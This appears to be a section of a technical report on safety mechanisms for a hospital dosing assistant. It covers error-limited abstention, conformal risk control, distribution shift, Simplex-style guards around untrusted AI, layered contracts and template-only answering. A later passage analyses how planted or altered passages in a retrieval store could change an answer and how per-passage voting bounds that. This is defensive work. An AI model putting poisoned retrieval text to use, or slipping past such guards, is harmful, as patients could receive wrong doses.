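The harm of a wrong answer is also hard to weigh against the harm of not answering. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of putting a number on an autopilot's decision to disengage. A hospital may find it easier to say that at most 2 percent of questions can end in a wrong dose than to say how many phone calls it would accept to avoid one. The rest of this section therefore starts from an error limit.

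### The risk-coverage curve

An error limit can apply to all questions or only to those the assistant answers. The joint error rate is the share of all questions that the assistant both answers and gets wrong. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers, so

selective risk = joint error rate / coverage

The builders measure how these change with the cut-off by running the assistant on a calibration set of 1,000 labelled cases held back from development. A pharmacist marks each answer.

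| Answer if the score is above | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 9 | 55% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 19 | 70% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 34 | 80% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| No cut-off | 1,000 | 90 | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on it. The builders can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. A hospital with a safety limit would normally set the maximum risk.

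Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers. Their program searches for the most permissive cut-off that keeps the selective risk, allowing for chance, below the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was about 93.5 percent accurate when it classified every image. With a target of 1 percent and 99.9 percent confidence in the limit, it classified 78.6 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. With a target of 5 percent, it classified 96.0 percent of the images.

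The method needs only a score that ranks answers from more to less reliable, and the score doesn't have to be a true probability. But the error rate depends heavily on how good the ranking is. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the same network had 10 percent error at 60 percent coverage with one score and more than 20 percent with another.

### Conformal risk control

The table describes 1,000 past cases, but the hospital cares about the next one. If the builders search the calibration set for the lowest cut-off that meets the limit, they will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a correction that works with any model and any score. For the assistant, the correction has four parts.

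1. **The loss.** Let Lᵢ(t) be 1 if the assistant answers case i wrongly at cut-off t, and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. The average of these losses is the joint error rate.
2. **Monotonicity.** Raising the cut-off can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, but it can't create a wrong answer. Each case's loss therefore stays the same or falls as t rises.
3. **The finite-sample correction.** The builders add one imaginary wrong answer to the n calibration cases. They then choose the lowest cut-off at which (errors + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the limit α.
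4. **Exchangeability.** The calibration cases and the next question must be like cards in a shuffled deck, so that every order is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one unchanging population meet this condition.

The imaginary error stands for the next question, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the builders could see the outcomes of all n + 1 cases, they would choose the lowest cut-off t′ at which the average loss was at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next question is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t′ is also at most α.

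The builders can't compute t′, but they can assume the worst case by counting the missing outcome as an error. This gives a cut-off t̂ at least as high as t′. Because the loss never increases as the cut-off rises, the expected loss at t̂ is no greater than at t′, so it is also at most α.

With 1,000 cases and a 2 percent limit, 19 errors pass because (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 1.998 percent, but 20 errors fail because (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 2.098 percent. If the twentieth error appears just below a score of 0.80, the builders set the cut-off at 0.80, and the assistant answers 70 percent of questions.

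The correction matters more in small sets. Even with no errors, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.02, so a hospital with fewer than 49 cases would have to let the assistant decline everything. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the hospital would need at least 999 cases. The correction has little effect in large sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases without tied scores, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which here is 1.8 percent.

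The 2 percent is an average over future questions and over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so the cut-off from this particular set may let the rate exceed 2 percent. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of tumour pixels that a program missed to 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit, partly because the test sets were also finite.

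A hospital that wants 95 percent confidence in its own cut-off needs a stricter test. For one cut-off fixed in advance, the exact binomial calculation allows 12 errors in 1,000 instead of 19.

### Limiting errors among the answers

A joint error rate of 2 percent at 70 percent coverage means a selective risk of about 2.9 percent (0.02 / 0.70). The hospital may care about the joint rate, because it determines how many wrong doses the assistant gives in a week. A nurse looking at an answer cares about selective risk. An assistant that answers 2 percent of questions and gets them all wrong has a joint error rate of 2 percent but a selective risk of 100 percent.

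Conformal risk control can't use selective risk directly as its loss, because selective risk isn't monotone. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, of which 2 are wrong. If a higher cut-off removes 50 right answers and neither wrong one, selective risk doubles from 2 to 4 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with non-monotone losses, their rule can exceed its risk limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotonicity keeps the chosen cut-off stable when one case is added or removed, and this stability controls the risk. Other stable methods can therefore control risk without a monotone loss.

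Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and Kotte's both directly limit selective risk, which is the risk among accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) gives joint guarantees for coverage and selective risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a third guarantee, for how useful answering is after accounting for the downsides of deferral.

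Kotte's procedure starts at the strictest cut-off, moves down a list fixed in advance, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that selective risk is below 3 percent. At each cut-off, the builders calculate the probability of seeing as few errors as they did if the true selective risk were 3 percent. The cut-off passes if that probability is below 5 percent. It is under 1 percent at a cut-off of 0.95, about 3 percent at 0.90 and about 38 percent at 0.80, so the first two pass and the third fails. The assistant therefore uses 0.90 and answers 55 percent of questions.

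At a limit of 2 percent, even the 0.95 cut-off fails, because an assistant with a true selective risk of 2 percent would make four or fewer errors in 400 answers about 10 percent of the time. The hospital would need more calibration cases or a better score.

Some targets force heavy abstention however good the score is. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, c its coverage and α the limit on selective risk. At most αc of all questions can be errors among the answers, and at most 1 − c can be errors among the refusals. So μ ≤ αc + 1 − c, which rearranges to

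share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With μ = 9 percent and α = 3 percent, the assistant would have to decline about 6 percent of questions if its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Because its score ranks some wrong answers above right ones, it has to decline 30 percent before the observed selective risk falls below 3 percent. It declines another 15 percent to give the hospital 95 percent confidence that the true selective risk is below 3 percent.

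Builders can calculate the minimum share of questions a system must decline before calibrating it. Kotte's models got 80.4 percent of Natural Questions items wrong on average, and a system with that error rate would have to decline at least 78.2 percent of them to keep errors among its answers to 10 percent. Across the study, the most successful of three methods certified only 80 of 716 configurations at strict targets.

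### A calibrated RAG system

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a system with two thresholds. The model first answers from memory, and the system accepts that answer if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise, the system searches for documents and the model answers again using them. The system accepts this second answer if its uncertainty is below the second threshold, and abstains if it is not.

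The two thresholds have to be chosen together, because the first determines which questions reach the second. The method tests a grid of threshold pairs. For each pair, it counts the M accepted answers in the calibration set and the K errors among them, then calculates the chance of K or fewer errors if the true selective risk were α. A pair passes if that chance is low enough. With hundreds of pairs, some would pass by luck, so the method limits the chance of any false pass to 10 percent. When a pair passes, its share of that 10 percent moves to its more permissive neighbours. The system uses the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

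The table shows how many correct answers each system kept under two limits on selective risk. The results are for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| System | Correct answers kept, 11% limit | Correct answers kept, 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 988 | 1,371 |
| Search every time | 1,390 | 1,876 |
| Thresholds set one stage at a time | 1,028 | 1,917 |
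| BalanceRAG | 1,643 | 2,073 |

BalanceRAG's measured error rates were 9.9 and 13.8 percent, so it met both limits. At the 15 percent limit it answered 77.0 percent of questions, compared with 50.9 percent when answering from memory alone. On two other question sets, searching every time usually kept slightly more correct answers than BalanceRAG did. On SQuAD v2 at the 11 percent limit, for example, it kept 1,546 and BalanceRAG kept 1,484. BalanceRAG's advantage on these two sets is mainly that it searches less often.

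A hospital couldn't use these thresholds unchanged. Error limits of 11 to 19 percent are far too high for drug doses. By default, Jia and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the reference answer, and a similarity score might well accept "give 400 mg" when the reference is "give 200 mg". The guarantee depends on marking answers correctly, so the hospital would need a pharmacist or an exact comparison of doses. It would also have to drop the first stage, because the hospital's envelope excludes doses from the model's memory.

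According to the paper, the thresholds may need updating if the questions, documents or model change substantially, and hospital protocols change often.

### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 calibration cases had misleading evidence. At the 0.80 cut-off, the assistant answered 4 of these 10 wrongly and 15 of the other 990, which accounts for the 19 errors. Its wrong-answer rates are about 40 percent on misleading cases and 1.5 percent on the rest. The 40 percent rate is close to the GRAB-RAG average under the abstention instruction.

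If m is the share of misleading cases, the joint error rate is

0.40m + 0.015(1 − m)

At m = 1 percent, the rate is about 1.9 percent. If the pharmacy then withdraws a batch of protocols, nobody updates the store, and m rises to 10 percent, the rate becomes 0.04 + 0.0135, or 5.35 percent. In 1,000 questions, the assistant gives about 53 wrong doses instead of 19, although its model and cut-off have not changed.

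The next question is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the 2 percent guarantee doesn't apply. By the same formula, the error rate passes 2 percent once misleading cases exceed just 1.3 percent of the total.

Kotte tested larger shifts by calibrating the cut-off on one dataset and using it on another. Fixed cut-offs missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 such transfers. All 16 were chosen so that the error rate without abstention was above the target.

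### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The builders could group cases by information condition and set a threshold for each group. If the joint error rate within every group is at most 2 percent, the overall rate is at most 2 percent whatever the mix of groups, because the overall rate is an average of the group rates. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops group-based control for language models.

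This takes many more labels. With only 10 misleading cases, even a perfect record gives (0 + 1)/11, or 9 percent, so the rule would make the assistant decline the whole group. The rule needs at least 49 misleading cases, and at one per hundred questions, the pharmacist would have to label about 4,900 questions to find them. The builders could plant false protocols to get more cases, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and then the two kinds wouldn't be exchangeable.

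A more basic difficulty is that the assistant must identify a question's group before it can apply the right threshold, and misleading evidence often prevents this.

Using the strictest group's threshold for every question avoids this, because the builders need to know which group each question belongs to only in the calibration set, but the assistant answers fewer questions. If the confidence score is no lower for misleading cases than for others, the assistant can avoid wrong answers on the misleading ones only by declining good questions at the same rate.

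### Weighting the calibration cases

Another way is to make the calibration set resemble the new mix. If misleading cases become ten times as common, the builders give each one a weight of 10. The rest fall from 99 to 90 percent of questions, so each gets a weight of 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when these weights are known and bounded, the builders can multiply each loss by its weight and apply the usual rule. The imaginary error now has the largest possible weight, 10:

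(10 × misleading errors + 0.91 × other errors + 10) / 1,001 ≤ 0.02

At the 0.80 cut-off, with 4 misleading errors and 15 others, the left side is about 6.4 percent, so the cut-off fails. The new rule allows either one misleading error and no other errors, or 11 other errors and no misleading ones. If the score can't separate misleading cases from good ones, reducing misleading errors from four to one means withholding about three-quarters of the assistant's answers.

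The hospital could do this without knowing the current mix by choosing the worst mix it wants to withstand and accepting the loss of coverage all year. But the guarantee holds only for that mix, and it assumes that misleading cases stay as hard as the ten in the calibration set.

When builders don't know the weights, they can sometimes estimate them by comparing the calibration inputs with new, unlabelled ones. This works only under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. An increase in questions about elderly patients would be covariate shift, but the withdrawal of a protocol would not, because it changes the right dose for the same question and passages.

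Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't require the builders to know what has changed. The weights wᵢ are fixed in advance, usually so that recent cases count for more, and the method limits how much reliability an unknown change can cost:

extra error ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if case i and the next question swap places. When the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so the weighting doesn't weaken the guarantee. Barber and colleagues state the result for sets of predictions, but it also applies to the joint error rate because each case's loss is either 0 or 1.

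Suppose the share of misleading cases rose from 1 to 10 percent just before the last 100 of the 1,000 calibration cases, and nothing else changed. For the 900 older cases, dᵢ is at most 0.172. With equal weights, the bound on the extra error is 15.5 percentage points. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the bound falls to 6.2 points. That is still three times the original 2 percent limit, so a hospital couldn't rely on it. The weights also add up to only about 99, which allows roughly one recent wrong answer.

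These bounds describe the worst case, and the method can do much better in practice. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to that target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from prediction sets to other kinds of loss.

### Updating the threshold in use

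Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the system learn from its errors as it goes. For the assistant, the builders replace the fixed 2 percent in the calibration rule with a working limit aₜ and change it after every question:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(0.02 − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the assistant gave a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how quickly the limit moves. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each wrong answer lowers the limit by 0.0049 and every other outcome raises it by 0.0001. These changes balance when one question in 50, or 2 percent, gets a wrong answer.

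The method makes no assumption about the mix of cases. If the limit starts at 0.02, five wrong answers in a row push it below zero, and the assistant then declines every question until the limit recovers. An argument that follows Gibbs and Candès's proof shows that the assistant can give at most 0.02T + 5 wrong answers in T questions. In 1,000 questions that is at most 25, even if every protocol in the store is false.

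A larger step reacts faster but makes the assistant erratic. With γ = 0.05, a single wrong answer at the starting limit would make it decline about the next 29 questions. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance and that adapt as that size changes.

Gibbs and Candès tested the original method on forecasts of stock volatility. A fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its target. They chose to plot four stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

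In Kotte's tests, adaptive updating missed the target on the same 14 of 16 transfers at all seven step sizes tried, though it helped when the change was gradual. It missed partly because the update controls the joint error rate, while Kotte's target was selective risk. The test may also contain a mistake. As printed, Kotte's update lowers the cut-off after an error, which would make the system answer more questions, the opposite of what Gibbs and Candès intended. Until someone checks the code, the result is weak evidence against adaptive updating.

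The method's main drawback is that it needs labels, which record whether each answer was right. A forecaster learns the true volatility of a stock the next day, whereas a nurse may never learn that a dose was wrong. Refusals need no label, because they count as zero, but a pharmacist would have to check every answer before the next question, so the assistant would save the pharmacist hardly any work. If the pharmacist instead checks answers weekly and the assistant gets 1,000 questions a week, the switch to 10 percent misleading cases could produce about 53 wrong doses before the first update.

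## Limiting what the system can do when its checks fail

Some of the about 53 wrong doses that nurses could receive before the first weekly review might be very large, because a confidence score can stay high when a protocol is false. The builders therefore also need limits that don't use the score. A program that blocks every dose above 400 mg might let most of these errors through, but it would block a dose of 4,000 mg. All figures for the assistant are illustrative.

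### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex is a design from control engineering that lets a machine use software nobody can verify. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller in reserve. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A dissertation from the same university (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

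*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a verified check tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorts the list in place of the fast program.

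A program can easily check the result of a sort, but often nobody can tell whether a controller's command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the command would leave the machine within the range where the simple controller can keep it stable. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

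The switch therefore has to act well before the machine reaches its safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit. The recoverable states, R, are a subset of the admissible states. If the simple controller takes over while the machine is in R, the machine stays in R. Engineers often shrink R by a margin that allows for how much the state can change between checks.

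In an illustrative example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs v² / 2a = 400 / 10 = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the lorry, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. If the decision module checks twice a second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the car could travel another 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the module must switch to the simple controller when the car is about 54.4 metres away.

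The same reasoning applies to repeated doses. Suppose a patient may have at most 1,000 mg of a drug in 24 hours, in single doses of up to 400 mg. A guard that reads only the total so far has to block further doses once that total exceeds 600 mg. If it waited until the total reached 1,000 mg, a patient who had already received 900 mg could get another 400 mg. A guard that adds the proposed dose to the total can allow the full 1,000 mg, because it checks the total that the dose would produce.

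A switching limit can also change during operation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes a rover that returns to its last power station when its battery runs low. Its simple navigation controller guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip. If the rover has used 40 units of energy since leaving the station, it must turn back while it still has 40 units plus a margin for the next step. The complex navigation controller gives no such guarantee, so navigation must switch to its simple controller at the same moment as the mission planner does.

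Finding R is the hard part. One common approximation is an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix. A computer can quickly test whether a state is inside the ellipsoid, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such approximations are conservative for nonlinear systems, so the switch acts earlier than necessary. The system in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the controllers' proposals while the machine runs, so engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. The paper's case studies include groups of F-16 aircraft that provably avoid collisions, even though the aircraft's neural-network controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands.

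The safety guarantee depends on the parts that engineers keep simple. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that safety is guaranteed only if both the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. According to Sha, the simple part must also run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it.

Simplex also needs a safe action to switch to. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that avoids collisions with the ground by rolling and pulling up. For the dosing assistant, the simplest action is to withhold the dose, but waiting may harm a patient with a severe infection, so the hospital also needs a fallback.

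### Simple guards around untrusted AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for putting simple guards around AI. Tests alone can't support a claim that failures are extremely rare. By the formula used for the stress tests, a limit of one failure in a million uses would take almost 3 million tests. Engineers of conventional critical software rely partly on understanding how it works, but nobody understands a trained neural network well enough for that. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise trusting the AI as little as possible and basing the safety claim on components that engineers can understand and verify.

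A guard works well when it can observe what it needs without AI. One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft is leaving the block, and conventional guidance can turn it back, whatever the AI commands.

But they admit that guards for many systems need AI themselves. The guard in a self-driving car may contain fully verified rules about distance and speed, but it also needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually come from machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and it never established where she was heading. Checking the car's actions against the same faulty information would have done little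 good.

For the dosing assistant, the equivalent of that picture is the patient's record. Suppose a drug's limit is 5 mg per kilogram, and a patient weighs 40 kg but the record says 80 kg. The right limit is 200 mg, but a guard that reads the same record allows 400 mg. A fixed maximum of 400 mg doesn't depend on the weight, but it allows the same overdose. A fixed maximum of 200 mg would prevent it, but would also block the highest permitted doses for everyone over 40 kg. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar choice in cars, where engineers can verify crude guards but not more precise ones.

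Their compromise is to use several layers. In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects the plant when it nears the edge of its normal range, and a verified shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its job is to make emergency shutdowns rare. The assistant could likewise have a weight-based check that prompts the nurse to weigh the patient again, with a fixed maximum as a backup.

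They also suggest switching between several simple guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions. The hospital could set a lower maximum for a ward of frail patients and use the bed number to select it. The choice would then depend on a correct bed number but not on a correct weight.

How much a guard helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the assistant. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 questions, and the guard misses 1 percent of dangerous doses. If the failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through once in 100,000 questions. But if half of the dangerous doses come from a wrong weight that the guard also uses, it misses all of those, and a dangerous dose gets through about once in 2,000 questions. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, because some situations are hard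 for both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies Simplex to perception, warns that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults, so it combines different kinds of algorithm.

A language model creates another problem for a dose guard, because the guard has to find the dose in the model's answer. If the model writes "two tablets", the guard can't check the dose without the strength of each tablet. The builders can require the model to put the drug, amount and unit in separate fields, and block any answer that leaves one empty. The nurse's screen should then show only those fields, because the model might write a different dose in the rest of its answer.

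Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, distinguish guards for the environment, for a component's health and for its behaviour. A dose limit is a behaviour guard. For the assistant, an environmental guard might check that the patient is an adult, and a health guard might check that the document store is still receiving updates.

### A chain of three guarantees

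An AI agent that carries out a plan can fail in ways that a limit on its final output won't catch. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can cover them all, because the information needed becomes available at different times. They propose three layers:

1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and the user's authority before the agent observes its surroundings.
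2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD), and decides how much freedom the agent may have.
3. The functional layer monitors and corrects the agent's actions while it carries them out.

In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms and bring water if residents need it. The user layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into its path.

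Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next, much as the rover's planner relied on a guarantee from navigation. Suppose each layer's guarantee holds in 99 percent of cases. Even if the three never fail on the same case, at least one fails in no more than 3 percent, so the system is safe in at least 97 percent:

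Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

This is true however the failures are related. The exact probability that all three layers hold is the probability that the user layer holds, times the probability that the operational layer holds given that the user layer does, times the probability that the functional layer holds given that both others do. To calculate it, the builders need enough data to estimate each factor.

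Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. This bound is wrong as printed. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 1 percent of cases. The system is safe in 99 percent of cases, but the formula subtracts 1 percent for each layer, adds 1 percent for each of the three pairs, and gives 100 percent. Adding only two of the pairs would give a valid bound. The mistake matters most when one language model serves several layers, because they are then more likely to fail together.

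In these formulas, the system counts as safe only if every layer holds, so three layers that fail on the same cases make fewer cases unsafe than three that fail on different cases. A backup guard, however, needs to fail on different cases from the AI, because it is useless if it fails on the same ones. Before combining two layers' failure rates, the builders therefore have to decide whether the layers cover different hazards or back each other up.

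The proposal's least developed part is its handling of changing conditions. A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, and a new language model requires new estimates of every probability. Estimating them is hard even for a fixed model, because the same instruction can lead to different plans and each step depends on earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues suggest "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. This requires measuring the size of a violation, which is easy for speed or distance, but nobody has a suitable measure for meaning. For example, "give 20 mg" and "give 200 mg" differ by only one character, but the second dose is ten times larger. Bensalem and colleagues leave both this measure and the updating of contracts during use as open problems.

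The assistant's operational layer also works from an estimate of the world. If the pharmacy has withdrawn a protocol without recording it, the layer will still approve the protocol, and every guarantee that follows will rest on a false assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that safe agents need at least three layers, but this is partly a matter of definition, because they would count any working design with fewer layers as having rebuilt the three inside one component. In one benchmark they cite, none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent for safety, and the agents did worse on behaviour (30.4 percent) than on content (68.4 percent). Bensalem and colleagues accept that these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. The paper doesn't report a test of the complete design, so it is most useful as a way to organize evidence about an agent.

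### Letting a model choose the question but not the value

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter limit for systems whose users can't check the answers. A language model may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. Fixed code computes the value from a question that the user has confirmed. Code and templates written by people who know the data define every question the system can answer, so a request outside that set can't reach the calculation.

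For the dosing assistant, the process would work like this:

1. A nurse asks how much of "the new antibiotic" to give the patient in bed 4. A model fills in the patient but leaves the drug blank, because the phrase could refer to either of two drugs.
2. Code looks for a stored question that matches the completed fields and finds that the drug is missing. The model asks which drug the nurse means.
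3. The nurse names it. The fields now match a template for the dose of one formulary drug for one adult.
4. The screen shows the full question, including the patient's name and the value and date of the last kidney test. The nurse confirms it.
5. Code looks up the standard dose, 400 mg, and the kidney result, 25. Because the result is below 30, the code halves the dose to 200 mg.
6. The model puts the result into a sentence.

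If the nurse asks for one dose to be given both by mouth and by drip, the code detects that the fields conflict, and the model prompts the nurse to choose. If the nurse asks about a child, no template fits, so the system lists the nearest questions it can answer.

Wu calls this structural abstention, in contrast to statistical abstention, where a system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Structural abstention needs no confidence score, so overconfidence can't cause the code to answer an unsupported question. But the model could still turn an unsupported question into a supported one, for example by ignoring the word "child". The nurse would have to notice this at step 4, unless the code also checked the patient's age.

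The approach can also detect questions that have no single right answer. Wu describes a sales database in which one shop can belong to two categories. If a user asks for the total sales of both, adding them counts some shops twice. A model that writes its own database query may make this mistake and return a plausible number. Wu's system detects the overlap and prompts the user to choose one category.

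The guarantee can fail at step 6. If a model writes the final sentence, it can output 2,000 mg when the code computed 200 mg. Wu lets a model phrase the reply, so the builders need code to insert the number and unit after the model has finished, or a fixed sentence in place of the model's.

Wu acknowledges that users may confirm a question without reading it and that a badly written template causes errors without warning. If a programmer enters the kidney rule as "above 30" instead of "below 30", the assistant will give wrong doses every day, and the confirmation screen will look normal.

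Wu's guarantees don't cover the age or truth of the stored data. Suppose the templates cover 800 of 1,000 questions, and the assistant draws evenly on the 920 protocols that passed the 12-month limit, 20 of which have been withdrawn. About 17 of the 800 answers will then come from withdrawn protocols, even though the code works as designed.

In this example, the assistant also declines the other 200 questions, even if a language model could have answered most of them correctly. Wu considers this tradeoff worthwhile when users act on answers they can't inspect, the same kinds of question recur, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. Routine dosing questions seem to meet all three conditions. The conditions are poorly suited to a doctor investigating an unusual reaction, whose questions will rarely fit a template.

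There is little evidence that the approach works in practice. Wu led work on a system of this kind at Apple that answered sales questions from a few thousand templates and ran for about two years. The paper gives no figures for its accuracy, speed or use, and the team never measured how often it answered, asked for more information or declined. No one has tested the central claim that users notice this system's failures more often than a generative system's. Wu also describes a hospital version for ward reports, such as the number of free beds, but it exists only as a worked example.

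Apple's team later began moving to a design in which a language model writes the database query and the database does the arithmetic. Wu presents this as support for the principle, because the model still doesn't calculate the number. But the database can return a wrong number if the model chooses the wrong table, and Wu lists "fluent wrong answer" as this design's failure mode. The change suggests that the team eventually valued wider coverage more than the strict guarantee. A hospital might prefer the guarantee, since a wrong dose is worse than a wrong sales figure.

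Wu extends the rule to agents, so a model may propose an action but never determine which action the system executes. He offers this as a hypothesis because he hasn't built such a system.

### Reading each passage separately

When a question has no template, the assistant must find the answer in text. When a model reads ten passages together, one false passage can affect how it uses the other nine.

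In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG, an isolate-then-aggregate retrieval method that limits the influence of a false passage. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program then combines the answers. In the simplest version, each passage gets one vote, so a false passage can change only its own vote.

Suppose the assistant reads ten passages about a dose. Seven support 200 mg, one supports 400 mg and two contain no answer. If someone alters two of the seven, the worst result is 5 to 3, and 200 mg still wins. If someone alters three, the result can be a 4 to 4 tie. In general, let a be the votes for the leading answer, b the votes for the runner-up and k the number of altered passages. Each altered passage can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the leader is certain to win if

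a − k > b + k, or a − b > 2k

Here a − b is 6, so altering any two passages cannot change the answer, however persuasive the altered text is. The same limit applies to new passages added to the store, because each one that reaches the top ten pushes out only one other. The calculation assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same passage, and that the program counts "200 mg" and "0.2 g" as votes for the same answer.

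This guarantee means only that a few changes can't alter the winning answer, which may still be wrong. Suppose the pharmacy reduced the dose from 400 mg to 200 mg yesterday. The search returns the new protocol and seven older documents that still say 400 mg. The old dose wins by 7 to 1, and the method ensures that it would still win after two further changes, even if both were corrections.

The count can also fail when sources copy from one another, which weakens the envelope's check on agreement between documents too. Suppose seven passages support 200 mg and one supports 400 mg, but five of the seven took their figure from the formulary. If someone enters 400 mg in the formulary by mistake and the error spreads to all five, 400 mg wins by 6 to 2. The original margin protected against two changed votes, but this one mistake changed five.

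The builders could give one vote to each original source. The seven passages would then count as three votes, one for the formulary group and one for each of the other two. If the passage supporting 400 mg is also independent, the result is 3 to 1. A single changed source could produce a tie, so the margin is much smaller than in the original count. The program needs provenance records showing where each document got its doses to count votes this way.

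Reading the passages separately also takes ten model runs instead of one, and it can miss answers that depend on several passages. If one passage gives the standard dose and another halves it for patients with poor kidney function, neither alone supports the right answer for those patients, and the first may produce a confident vote for the full dose.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
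|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine stays in admissible states | It starts in a recoverable state, and the state readings, switch and simple controller are sound | The switch may act early and reduce performance |
| Simple guard | No output exceeds a fixed limit | The limit is right and the guard reads the actual output | It allows smaller errors and may block unusual but correct outputs |
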